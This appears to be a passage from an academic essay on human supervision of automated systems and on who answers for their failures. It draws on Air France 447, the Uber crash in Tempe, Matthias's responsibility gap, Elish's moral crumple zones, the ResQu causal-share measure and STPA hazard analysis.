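The crew had full authority over the aircraft, and its controls worked. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the aircraft climbed more slowly. For about half a minute before the captain returned, the crew also had consistent airspeed readings and a continuous stall warning. They had most of the information they needed but didn't work out what it meant. The BEA's *Final Report* (2012) lists their failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it as part of the sequence that led to the accident. The pilots' magazine *Flying* adds, in its account of the report, that they failed to diagnose the stall.

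The warning then became misleading. It stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled, because the speed readings had become invalid, and started again when the pilot flying lowered the nose. Lowering the nose was correct, but he could easily have concluded from the warning that it was making matters worse.

Lack of practice probably contributed. In the previous 30 days the pilot flying had spent 61 hours in the air but made only two take-offs and one landing. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* says that neither copilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or with doubtful airspeed readings. However, the BEA records that both had done a simulator exercise on doubtful airspeed in the previous six months, though apparently not at high altitude.

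The accident supports Leveson's view that a controller needs an accurate model of the process as well as instruments and working controls. It also supports Flemisch's rule, because the crew's authority far exceeded their ability in those minutes. The joint view helps explain the confusion over who was flying and the warning that stopped at the wrong time. An investigator who looked only at one pilot's decisions could miss both. Chin and colleagues would add that the crew had an obvious goal, to keep the aircraft in the air, and lost the ability to achieve it. But a single accident can't show how often supervisors lose control like this.

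### Better displays

One reply to the critics is that supervisors lose awareness because designers give them poor information. Bainbridge herself wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and Flight 447's autopilot did so by disconnecting. The crew then needed clear information about the aircraft's state. Its wings were meeting the air at more than 40 degrees, and displaying that angle might have made the stall easier to recognise.

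Designers may also need to take information away. The flight director is a display that shows a pilot how to move the aircraft's nose to follow a chosen path. According to AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012), the pilot flying may have been following its commands when he pulled up. Investigators had to reconstruct what it showed because the flight recorder hadn't stored it. If the reconstruction is right, showing no commands would have been better than showing those.

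Displays directly improve observability, so this reply fits the feedback-loop account well. It helps less when a supervisor sees the information but has stopped working with it, which is the problem Endsley and Kiris identified.

### Shared control

If passive watching is the problem, designers can keep the person active. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined arrangements between fully manual and fully automatic control, which researchers had suggested as a way to keep operators involved and aware. The driving experiment also suggests that this helps, since drivers reacted faster when they shared the steering.

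Some carmakers already sell a form of it, in which the car keeps helping to centre itself while the driver steers within the lane. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, found that Ford's and Nissan's systems worked this way at the time of their study, while Tesla's and General Motors' did not.

Sharing control has drawbacks. A driver who has to keep steering gets less rest, and rest is much of the reason she bought the system. Some participants in the driving experiment disliked feeling the wheel push against them, and one felt less responsible when it forced her into a move. Sharing can also leave people unsure who is in charge, as seems to have happened on Flight 447 when both copilots moved their sticks at the same time. It works best when each side can tell what the other is doing, for example through the force on a steering wheel.

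This reply fits the joint view best because it changes how people and machines work together instead of trying to improve either one alone.

### Longer handovers

A designer can also give the supervisor more time, in line with Flemisch's rule. A minute's warning before roadworks would be enough for nearly all drivers, since the slowest in some studies needed 26 seconds to take over.

A machine can give a warning only if it detects that it is about to fail. The car in the driving experiment steered towards the motorcyclist without detecting a problem, so no handover period would have helped. The autopilot of Flight 447 couldn't predict that ice would block the probes.

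Having more time also helps only if the supervisor can use it. The crew had 4 minutes and 23 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the end of the recordings, far longer than a driver gets. But the continuous stall warning began after 46 seconds, and the aircraft became harder to save while they tried to understand what was happening.

### Removing the supervisor

The most radical reply is to stop relying on a supervisor at all. To see what this involves, suppose a car's software makes 100 dangerous mistakes in a million kilometres and an alert driver catches 95, leaving 5 crashes. A better version makes only 10, but the driver now sees mistakes so rarely that she catches only 7, leaving 3 crashes.

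The better car is safer even though its driver has become much worse at supervising. If she caught only 4 of the 10 mistakes, there would be 6 crashes, and the better software would have made the car more dangerous. Critics of supervision are right to worry about this, but without her there would be 10 crashes, so even a poor supervisor is useful as long as she doesn't cause many crashes by intervening wrongly.

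A carmaker could keep the driver as an extra safeguard without claiming that she is in control. It would have to test which failures similar drivers still catch after months of uneventful driving, and make the software safe enough to sell even if she catches only those. The car would need to respond automatically to failures she can't catch, for example by pulling over.

An aircraft can't pull over when its instruments fail. Engineers might have automated the response to lost airspeed readings, since pilots already had a procedure for it. But if an aircraft had no crew, engineers would have to automate the response to every failure that could bring it down, including those for which nobody has yet written a procedure.

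## Whether anyone can answer for what they did not control

If a carmaker removes the supervisor and its car then injures someone in a way nobody foresaw, there is no driver to question, and the carmaker may say it couldn't have known what its software would do. Porter and colleagues require both control and foresight for answerability, so no one seems answerable in this case.

### Matthias's argument

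In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) makes this argument about machines that keep learning while people use them. He begins with the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, a person must know the relevant facts, be able to decide freely, and have suitable alternatives. He credits this idea to Fischer and Ravizza, but the demand for alternatives is stricter than their theory, which allows that a person can be responsible for an outcome she couldn't have avoided.

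With an ordinary machine, control passes from the manufacturer to the user through the operating manual. The manual describes what the machine will do, and anyone who uses it as instructed accepts responsibility for the result. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

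Sometimes nobody is responsible for an accident. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame, and society shares the cost through taxes or insurance.

He thinks learning machines make such cases much more common. In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower learn by trial and error where people are likely to be waiting. One day they leave an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer didn't program the lifts to do this and couldn't have predicted it. In another example, a robot pet learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and it runs into a child.

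More careful engineering can't remove these errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. A neural network also contains no list of what it has learned, so people can only test how it behaves. If it keeps learning, earlier test results may no longer apply. An expert can't always supervise it either. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, which nobody would need if a pathologist could check every result.

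The argument has five steps, and each of the main replies accepts some and rejects others.

| Step | Claim | Reply that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | People are responsible only for what they know enough about and control | People can accept responsibility in advance |
| Learning | Nobody knows or controls enough about some of what a learning machine does | Existing practices are enough |
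| Harm | Some of those actions harm people | None |
| Gap | Nobody is responsible for those harms | None, if the steps above are true |
| Urgency | This is a problem that society must solve | Some gaps are welcome |

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. The law can make an owner or employer pay for harm without proof that they did anything wrong, so a child injured by the robot might receive compensation even if nobody deserves blame.

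The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents his claim as a matter of degree. The less people can control a technology, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for what it does. This version is easier to defend, since a manufacturer usually has only partial control.

### Closing the gap

Some philosophers accept the whole argument and conclude that people must change the technology or stop using it. In 2007 Robert Sparrow argued similarly that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons if nobody can be responsible for the deaths they cause.

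The best argument for this view is that victims are owed more than money. A father whose son dies in an attack may want someone to explain why it happened and accept that it was wrong, which an insurance payment doesn't do. People who don't expect to have to explain such deaths also have less reason to prevent them.

Matthias thought that giving up learning machines was unrealistic, because tasks like traffic control are too complicated for simpler machines. But companies and governments can restrict learning machines without banning them. A carmaker can stop its software from learning after sale and test each version before releasing it. The software may still be hard to understand, but the company will have tested the version on the road. A government could also allow learning lifts while refusing learning weapons, since making someone late is much less serious than killing a civilian.

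### Relying on existing practices

Others think the gap is an illusion. The best argument for this view is that manufacturers know enough to be held responsible. Suppose a company sells 10,000 robot pets, and its tests suggest that one in 1,000 will knock over a child each year. The company can't predict which children, but it can expect about ten injuries a year. It also controls whether to sell the robots, how fast they can run and what it tells parents on the box, so it can answer for those decisions.

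Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He writes that a statistic, such as 97 per cent of lifts running within 1 per cent of their best, doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. But people often answer for risks without being able to predict the particular harm, as a man does when he fires a gun into a crowd without knowing whom he will hit. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, though it may matter most to someone the lift has harmed.

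Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, because holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Peter Königs was more cautious in 2022, challenging those who believe in gaps to say exactly when they occur and why anyone should worry about them if they do.

The case of Herbert, the hiring manager Kozlovski described in 2025, shows both the strength and the limit of this reply. Herbert couldn't explain the biased program's recommendation, but a director who could have tested the program for bias can answer for not doing so. Suppose, though, that the company had made every reasonable check and the program still failed in a way no one had foreseen. The director could answer for her decision to use it, but nobody would be to blame for the failure. Existing practices already allow for this, as when a well-maintained bridge collapses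 in an unprecedented flood.

### Welcoming some gaps

John Danaher argued in 2022 that machines can create responsibility gaps, but that these are not always bad. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two dying patients may feel guilty whichever she chooses, and a family may blame her for the rest of her life. Letting a machine choose could spare her some of this guilt and blame.

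This argument is most persuasive where the choice really is tragic and the machine chooses no worse than a person would. But the hospital still has to select the machine and decide what it should consider, so much of the responsibility moves to the hospital. A public rule or a lottery could also relieve the doctor. A hospital that was short of beds because its managers had wasted money would also have a strong incentive to describe the resulting deaths as the outcome of tragic choices.

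### Accepting responsibility in advance

In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility beforehand for whatever an autonomous weapon does. They thereby reject the claim that responsibility always requires control. People make such commitments in everyday life. A woman who promises to pay her neighbour for any window her son breaks owes the money even if he breaks one while she is at work and cannot stop him.

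Someone who promises in advance to answer for a harm can take on a duty to pay, apologise and explain what happened, even if they didn't cause it. But the promise can't make them guilty or deserving of blame, just as an innocent man doesn't become a thief by agreeing to go to prison in a thief's place.

It also matters who accepts responsibility and under what conditions. A general who could have refused to use the weapon takes a real risk by accepting responsibility for it, so she has a reason to check it carefully. A driver who has to tap "I agree" before her car will start has much less choice and can't check the software. Matthias held that a user accepts responsibility by using a machine as the manual instructs, but only because the manual lets her predict what the machine will do.

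Baum and colleagues (2026) argue that the professor must answer for her correspondence agent because she could have taken precautions. This is a better basis for responsibility than a bare promise, but it works less well for someone who had no useful precautions to take.

### The moral crumple zone

The dispute about gaps concerns harms for which nobody seems responsible, but in practice people often find somebody to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that they may choose an operator who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

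A responsibility gap, where too few people seem responsible, can occur together with a moral crumple zone, where one person gets too much of the blame. When an accident has many causes and it is hard to work out who should answer for them, the person nearest the controls is easy to blame.

Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. Two days earlier, someone had left other valves closed after a test, and nothing in the control room indicated this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level. They relied on the level in a different tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

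Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission's report described systemic problems but said that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. The operators did make the accident worse. But other people had designed the control room, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with a pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks.

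Certification can have a similar effect. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Officials certify the software alone, although it works with a crew in flight. If the handover then goes wrong, as on Air France 447, only the pilot can be judged to have failed.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The cause was a software error that appeared when technicians quickly typed a particular series of commands. The machine then showed that it hadn't delivered a dose when it had. A *New York Times* headline in 1986 attributed one patient's death to a computer mistake. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to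 the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones mainly after accidents that get a lot of attention immediately.

Elish's argument is plausible, but it rests on a few famous accidents and the headlines about them. It doesn't show how often people blame operators unfairly, and some operators deserve much of the blame they get. One of her examples, a fatal crash in Arizona, turned out to be less clear than it seemed when she wrote.

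### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

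| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman. The software classifies her as a vehicle that is not in the car's path. |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object that isn't moving. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Her classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object. |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane. |
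| 1.5 | She is an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | She is a bicycle directly in the car's path, and there is no longer room to steer around her. A one-second delay on braking begins. |
| 0.2 | The delay ends. An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel. The car is travelling at about 63 km/h. |

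The sensors detected the woman when she was more than 100 metres away. But each time the software changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

Uber had limited the braking in several ways. It had introduced the one-second delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but no alarm sounded when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car would slow gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

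When the car detected the emergency, it was travelling at about 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had braked from that moment at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, its speed on impact would have been √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22), or about 8 metres per second (roughly 29 km/h). This assumes that full braking begins instantly, but brakes take time to reach full force, and Uber had also restricted how quickly the software could increase that force.

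Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking were switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

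The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction at that time. The investigators also found that she would have had a clear view of the woman for at least 5.6 seconds, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her or reduce the impact.

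Uber had made inattention more likely. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the recordings. In under a year it had found 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, yet investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

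The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also counted as a factor that the woman had crossed outside a crosswalk with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. But the NTSB doesn't assign fault or blame, and American law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages.

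Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The Tempe crash is a poor example of a responsibility gap, because several people could answer for it. The software did something its designers hadn't intended, but they could easily have foreseen that people would walk across roads, and they had chosen the braking rules deliberately. The operator knew her duty and could have done it.

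The Uber crash is a better example of a moral crumple zone, though not a pure one, because the operator bears some responsibility. Watching an automated car for hours is difficult, as Bainbridge's work suggests, but the operator could easily have avoided streaming a television show, and she is responsible for that choice. The crash still fits Elish's account because she was prosecuted, while the people who removed the second operator and switched off the Volvo's automatic braking were not, even though they had more power over the risk.

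### How people divide blame between driver and car

When a person and a machine both make mistakes, prosecutors and juries have to divide the blame between them. In experiments published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to do this for imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the main one, and either could be a human or a machine. In some cars the machine drove and a person could take over, and in others the roles were reversed.

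The researchers also varied which drivers made a mistake. In one kind of crash, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly took over and hit the pedestrian, so only the second driver made a mistake. In the other, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both made mistakes.

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Both failed in the Tempe crash, where the software did not brake and the operator did not take over. Awad and colleagues worried that if juries set the standards for shared driving, carmakers would face too little pressure to fix their software, and suggested that national regulation might be needed.

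People don't always blame machines less than humans. In 2021 Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for mistakes made in the same situations. This is compatible with the earlier result, because their study compared drivers who were each in sole charge, while the earlier one involved shared control. People may expect a lot from a machine that drives alone but think a human who is there to supervise should have caught its mistake.

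All these participants judged short imaginary stories. A jury hears evidence for days and may learn why a company switched off its brakes, so it could divide the blame differently. The experiments also show only how people assign blame, not how they should.

### Measuring a person's causal share

The engineers Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer have tried to measure a person's causal responsibility when she works with a machine. By this they mean how much of the outcome comes from her rather than from the machine. They don't try to settle who deserves blame for it.

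*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* defines this using entropy, the measure of unpredictability that Conant and Ashby used. Suppose a machine gives advice, Y, and a person then chooses an action, X. Her causal share is

share = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) ÷ H(X)

H(X) is the entropy of her actions, H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once the machine's advice is known, and H(X,Y) is the entropy of advice and action together. Her share is 0 if knowing the advice lets an observer predict exactly what she will do, and 1 if it doesn't help at all.

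For example, a machine inspects parts on a production line and recommends rejecting half of them. The inspector makes the final decision and departs from its advice 5 per cent of the time, equally often in each direction. She therefore also rejects half the parts, and H(X) is 1 bit. Once an observer knows the advice, there is a 95 per cent chance that she follows it and a 5 per cent chance that she doesn't. The remaining entropy is

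−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286

Dividing by 1 gives a share of about 0.29. This is much higher than 5 per cent because the measure counts unpredictability, and rare departures are hard to predict.

The second version of the formula gives the same answer. The machine's advice has an entropy of 1 bit, and advice and action together have 1.286 bits, a difference of 0.286. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) has H(X) in place of H(Y) in the numerator, which must be a misprint. The inspector's result is unaffected because H(X) and H(Y) are both 1. But suppose a broken machine recommends accepting every part, and she ignores it and rejects half. She alone determines the outcome, so her share should be 1. The correct formula gives (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1, but the misprinted one gives (1 − 1) ÷ 1 = 0.

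The model also predicts that the person's share falls as the machine improves. Sensitivity measures how well a person or machine can tell two kinds of thing apart, such as targets and harmless objects. If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, a rational person should rely on it so heavily that her share falls below 20 per cent. At more than three times, her share is close to zero, even if she has the final say. These predictions assume that she knows how good the machine is and wants the same results as its designers. If she cares much more than they do about avoiding false alarms, she should follow its advice less, and her share rises.

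Douer and Meyer tested these predictions in two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with help from systems of differing quality. The researchers calculated each participant's causal share from their actions and asked participants how much they felt they had contributed. The predictions correlated strongly with both measures, except among people who were poor at the task and had a much better machine. These people relied on the machine less than they should have, and so took on more responsibility than the model predicted.

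This suggests that people's sense of their own contribution is fairly accurate in a simple task, as it was in Berberian's autopilot experiment. It also shows that a larger contribution isn't necessarily better, since those participants contributed more by ignoring good advice.

### Why a causal share doesn't settle blame

The measure has some odd results if someone mistakes it for a measure of control or blame. Here is the inspector's share for different rates of departure from the machine's advice:

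| How often she departs from the advice | Her causal share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1 per cent of the time | 0.08 |
| 5 per cent | 0.29 |
| 20 per cent | 0.72 |
| 50 per cent | 1 |
| 95 per cent | 0.29 |
| Always | 0 |

An inspector who tosses a coin for each part departs from the machine's advice half the time and has a share of 1, though she is hardly in control of quality. An inspector who deliberately always does the opposite of what the machine recommends has a share of 0, because her actions can be predicted perfectly from the advice, but she would still be to blame for the faulty parts she let through.

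The score also counts good and bad departures alike. An inspector who departs from the machine's advice on 5 per cent of parts has the same share whether those departures are all corrections of its errors or all careless mistakes. An inspector who checks every part and rightly agrees with the machine each time has a share of 0, as does one who accepts its advice without checking, though only the second has failed in her duty.

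The causal share is an average over many events, but blame usually concerns a particular one. One measure for single events gives a person a score of 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before her action decided the outcome. If a committee of five votes unanimously for something that needs three votes, two other members would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each member scores 1/3.

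In the Tempe crash, this measure would probably give the operator a score of 1, because the pedestrian would probably have lived if the operator had been watching the road. It would probably also give a 1 to whoever switched off the Volvo's automatic braking. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so a high score for the operator doesn't lower anyone else's, and her responsibility doesn't rule out Uber's. But the measure doesn't account for what each of them knew or what their duties were.

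Douer and Meyer recognise that causal, moral and legal responsibility are different. They hope their measure will reveal jobs that require a person to supervise but give them almost no influence, including cases of the double bind. A company could calculate the measure before hiring anyone, and a result near zero would be a good reason to reconsider holding the person in that job responsible for the outcome.

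A supervisor with a low share can still be useful. Suppose the inspector overrules the machine on only one part in 1,000, but each time stops a cracked brake disc from reaching a car. Her share is about 0.01 because the measure is based on how often she makes a difference, regardless of how much depends on it.

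## Whether the three must meet in one person, or can be spread across an organisation

An inspector who overrules a machine on one part in 1,000 may save a life, but she depends on other people for almost everything else. An engineer chose the machine, a manager set the line's speed, and a supplier wrote the software. Together they may have all the awareness, responsibility and power that control requires, although none of them has all three.

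Some people think one identifiable person should know what a system is doing, answer for it and be able to change it, as an aircraft's captain does. Others think an organisation can divide awareness, responsibility and power among many people, provided that everyone with a duty gets the information and authority to carry it out.

### The case for one person in charge

Billings's premise, that pilots who stay responsible for a flight must keep authority over it, is a version of the first view. A single commander can act at once when an engine fails, because she doesn't have to wait for others to agree. She also can't assume that a colleague is dealing with the problem, as each group of Milstar developers assumed about the satellite's data tape. If something goes wrong, the victims also know whom to ask for an explanation.

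In large organisations, so many people often contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to determine who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. According to *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023), he later used the 2007 banking crisis and the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill as examples, noting that it is unfair how some people avoid blame in such cases while others take it.

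But even a captain has all three only for decisions made in flight. She didn't design the aircraft or service its engines, and she can't check most of the work of the people who did. If an airline made her responsible for all of it, her responsibility would far exceed her authority and ability. Thompson's own remedy also spread responsibility, by adding bodies with a duty of oversight and giving conflicting responsibilities to different people. For example, the manager who has to meet a launch date shouldn't also decide whether it is safe to launch.

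### Layers of controllers

Leveson makes the engineering case for dividing the three. She describes a regulated industry as a control structure with several layers. A legislature constrains a regulator, which constrains companies, whose managers constrain the people operating the equipment. Commands and rules go down, and reports come back up. Each layer controls the one beneath it and has to meet the same four conditions of control as a thermostat or a pilot.

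Suppose a group at an aircraft manufacturer analyses the hazards of a new design. The group's manager must make sure it has the skills, resources and authority to do this, and senior managers must check that designers use the results. The manufacturer must also tell airlines what it assumed about how they would fly the aircraft, and airlines must report how the aircraft performs. No individual could do all this work, but Leveson thinks the structure can keep passengers safe if each part does its job.

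Awareness differs between layers too. The manager of an oil refinery needs to know the condition of its safety equipment and how well its workers are trained. The head of the global company that owns it needs to know much less about that refinery, but more about how it compares with the company's other refineries.

Leveson thinks a higher layer can exercise control by setting objectives and letting the layer below decide how to meet them, but it still has to find out whether they are being met. Investigators of both the Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander losses found that managers had badly handled a change to this looser style of control.

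### Delay between layers

Information and commands take time to pass between layers, and Leveson warns that this delay can make control ineffective. Safety standards can take years to write, by which time engineers may be using a different technology.

Parts of a control structure can also change at different speeds. In 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighters had new jam-resistant radios whose signals the helicopters' older radios couldn't receive. The F-15 pilots could have reached the helicopters by switching to an older mode. Commanders had given them a list of aircraft that required it, but the list left out Black Hawks, so the pilots didn't know they needed to switch.

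Organisations often deal with delay by giving more responsibility to lower layers, which get information sooner. Suppose a chemical tank will burst ten minutes after it starts to overheat. The operator takes two minutes to reach her supervisor, who takes six to reach the plant manager, and the order to shut down takes four to come back. Because this takes twelve minutes in total, the operator must have the authority to shut down the tank herself. Several managers can share the decision to buy a better cooling system, which can take months.

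How far an organisation can divide awareness, responsibility and power depends partly on how fast things go wrong. In an emergency there is no time to pass a message, so awareness and power have to meet in one person or machine. Other people can still be responsible for whether that person has the right training and equipment.

### Using STPA to find separations

Analysts can use Leveson's hazard analysis method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), to find where awareness, responsibility and power have become separated. The handbook she and John Thomas published in 2018 divides the method into four steps. A hospital pump that gives a patient a strong painkiller shows how the steps work.

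1. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is the patient's death, and the hazard is that she receives more painkiller than she can tolerate.
2. They draw the control structure. The pharmacy sets maximum doses in the pump's software, a doctor prescribes the drug, and a nurse programs the pump. A monitor shows the nurse how the patient is breathing.
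3. They take each command in the drawing and look for ways it could be unsafe.
4. They work out scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command.

The third step uses the four kinds of harmful command that Leveson also uses to explain accidents. Applied to the nurse's command to stop the pump, they look like this:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The patient's breathing slows, but the nurse leaves the pump running |
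| Given when it causes harm | The nurse stops the pump while the patient is breathing well and in severe pain |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse stops the pump ten minutes after breathing slows |
| Ended too soon or continued too long | The nurse pauses the pump but restarts it before breathing recovers |

In the fourth step, analysts might find several reasons why the nurse would leave the pump running. The alarm might sound at an empty desk, so she is unaware of it. She might hear it but lack the authority to stop the pump without permission from a doctor who is in the operating theatre. Or it might sound during a change of shift, when each nurse thinks the patient is the other's responsibility. An analysis that looked only for broken parts would miss these scenarios, because nothing in them has broken.

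*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes that the approach behind STPA favours redesigning a system to remove a hazard. The hospital could, for instance, use a syringe too small to hold a dangerous dose. The patient would then be safe from an overdose even if nobody heard the alarm.

### Mapping who has which duty

STPA starts with commands and feedback, whereas a method developed at the University of York starts with duties. Ryan and colleagues draw a diagram of the people, institutions and AI systems involved, and connect each to its tasks and to what those tasks produce, such as a warning or a set of data. They then use a list of prompts to check whether any task is missing, insufficient, incorrect, early, late or in conflict with another, and whether any has gone to the wrong person or to someone with too much to do.

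They tried the method on a program they were developing for people with type 2 diabetes. It predicts whether a patient has a high or low risk of a related condition, or of an event such as a heart attack, within six months. A doctor sees the prediction during a consultation and can ignore it.

The diagram shows the people behind the doctor: the program's developers, the many people who wrote the software tools they used, and staff at many clinics who had filled in the patient database over the years. The analysis showed that somebody needed to be assigned to check the tools, and that many of the remedies for a wrong prediction fell to the doctor, who was supposed to consult the program's explanation, discuss the result with the patient and rely on her own expertise.

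Each remedy is reasonable, but together they could overload her. Three remedies that took two minutes each would fill six minutes of a ten-minute consultation. Ryan and colleagues worry that she could become a "liability sink", much like Elish's moral crumple zone.

They also mapped the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. Their diagram connects the driver's late reaction to the software's late warning, and the warning to Uber's poor risk analysis. They hold Uber morally responsible for its weak safety culture, but treat it only as a cause of the poor risk analysis, not as morally responsible for it, because staff may have been under severe pressure. This is too generous to the company. A company can't excuse itself by citing pressure that its own managers put on an engineer, even if that pressure may excuse the engineer. The diagram shows Uber as a single institution because the public documents didn't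 name the individuals, so it can't separate the responsibility of staff from that of the company.

### The semantic, responsibility and liability gaps

Even when every duty is assigned, there can still be problems that nobody can solve. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) describe three such gaps in *Mind the Gaps* and attribute all three to unpredictable surroundings, complex systems and the transfer of decisions from people to machines.

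The semantic gap is the difference between what people want a system to do and what its specification requires. People want a car to drive safely through a city, but nobody can list every situation it will meet. A human driver knows when to cross a solid white line to get past an obstacle. Developers can train software on examples instead of writing rules, but then they have to show that it learned what they intended. The software might give an object an 83 per cent chance of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26 per cent in the next, although the two frames look the same to a person.

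Burton and colleagues find the same gap in AI Clinician, a program that advises on treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It uses 48 measurements to place a patient in one of 750 states, without taking into account how she reached that state. If a patient already has too much fluid but her electronic record doesn't show it, the program might recommend more, even though a doctor could see the problem.

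Burton and colleagues think designers can narrow Matthias's responsibility gap by agreeing beforehand on how a system should handle difficult cases. They borrow a method called reflective equilibrium from the philosopher John Rawls. A team judges particular cases, compares its judgements with its general principles, and revises either until they fit. Designers who have done this know more about what they are releasing and have more control over it, so it is fairer to hold them responsible. But the method doesn't cover what happens after the design is finished.

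The liability gap arises when a victim can't get compensation, and it matters most for organisations that divide up their work. In English law, a hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of a doctor it employs. Under this rule, called vicarious liability, the organisation as a whole is answerable for a task it has given to one of its staff.

But vicarious liability applies only if somebody has committed a legal wrong, and a machine can't commit one because it isn't a legal person. If the hospital replaces the doctor with a machine that makes the same mistake, the patient has to show that the hospital was careless or that the product was defective. The manufacturer has a defence if the defect arose after the product left its hands. This defence is a particular problem with software that keeps learning.

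Burton and colleagues propose "tech neutrality", so that the law doesn't give organisations a perverse incentive to choose a machine. In Britain, an act of 2018 closed part of the gap for cars by making the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself.

### Whether these methods find what others miss

The York group's *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) gives the best direct comparison. It first analyses the crash with a bow-tie diagram, a common tool in rail and aviation. The diagram puts a dangerous event in the middle, the barriers that should prevent it on the left, and those that should limit the harm on the right.

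Their bow-tie diagram showed the roles of Uber, the driver and the emergency services. It left out the regulators and the pressure from Uber's directors, which official and academic studies of the crash had identified as causes. One reason is that such diagrams show only barriers that exist, and Arizona had so little oversight of automated cars that there was no barrier to draw. When Ryan Conmy and colleagues instead listed the official findings by role, the list included the regulators.

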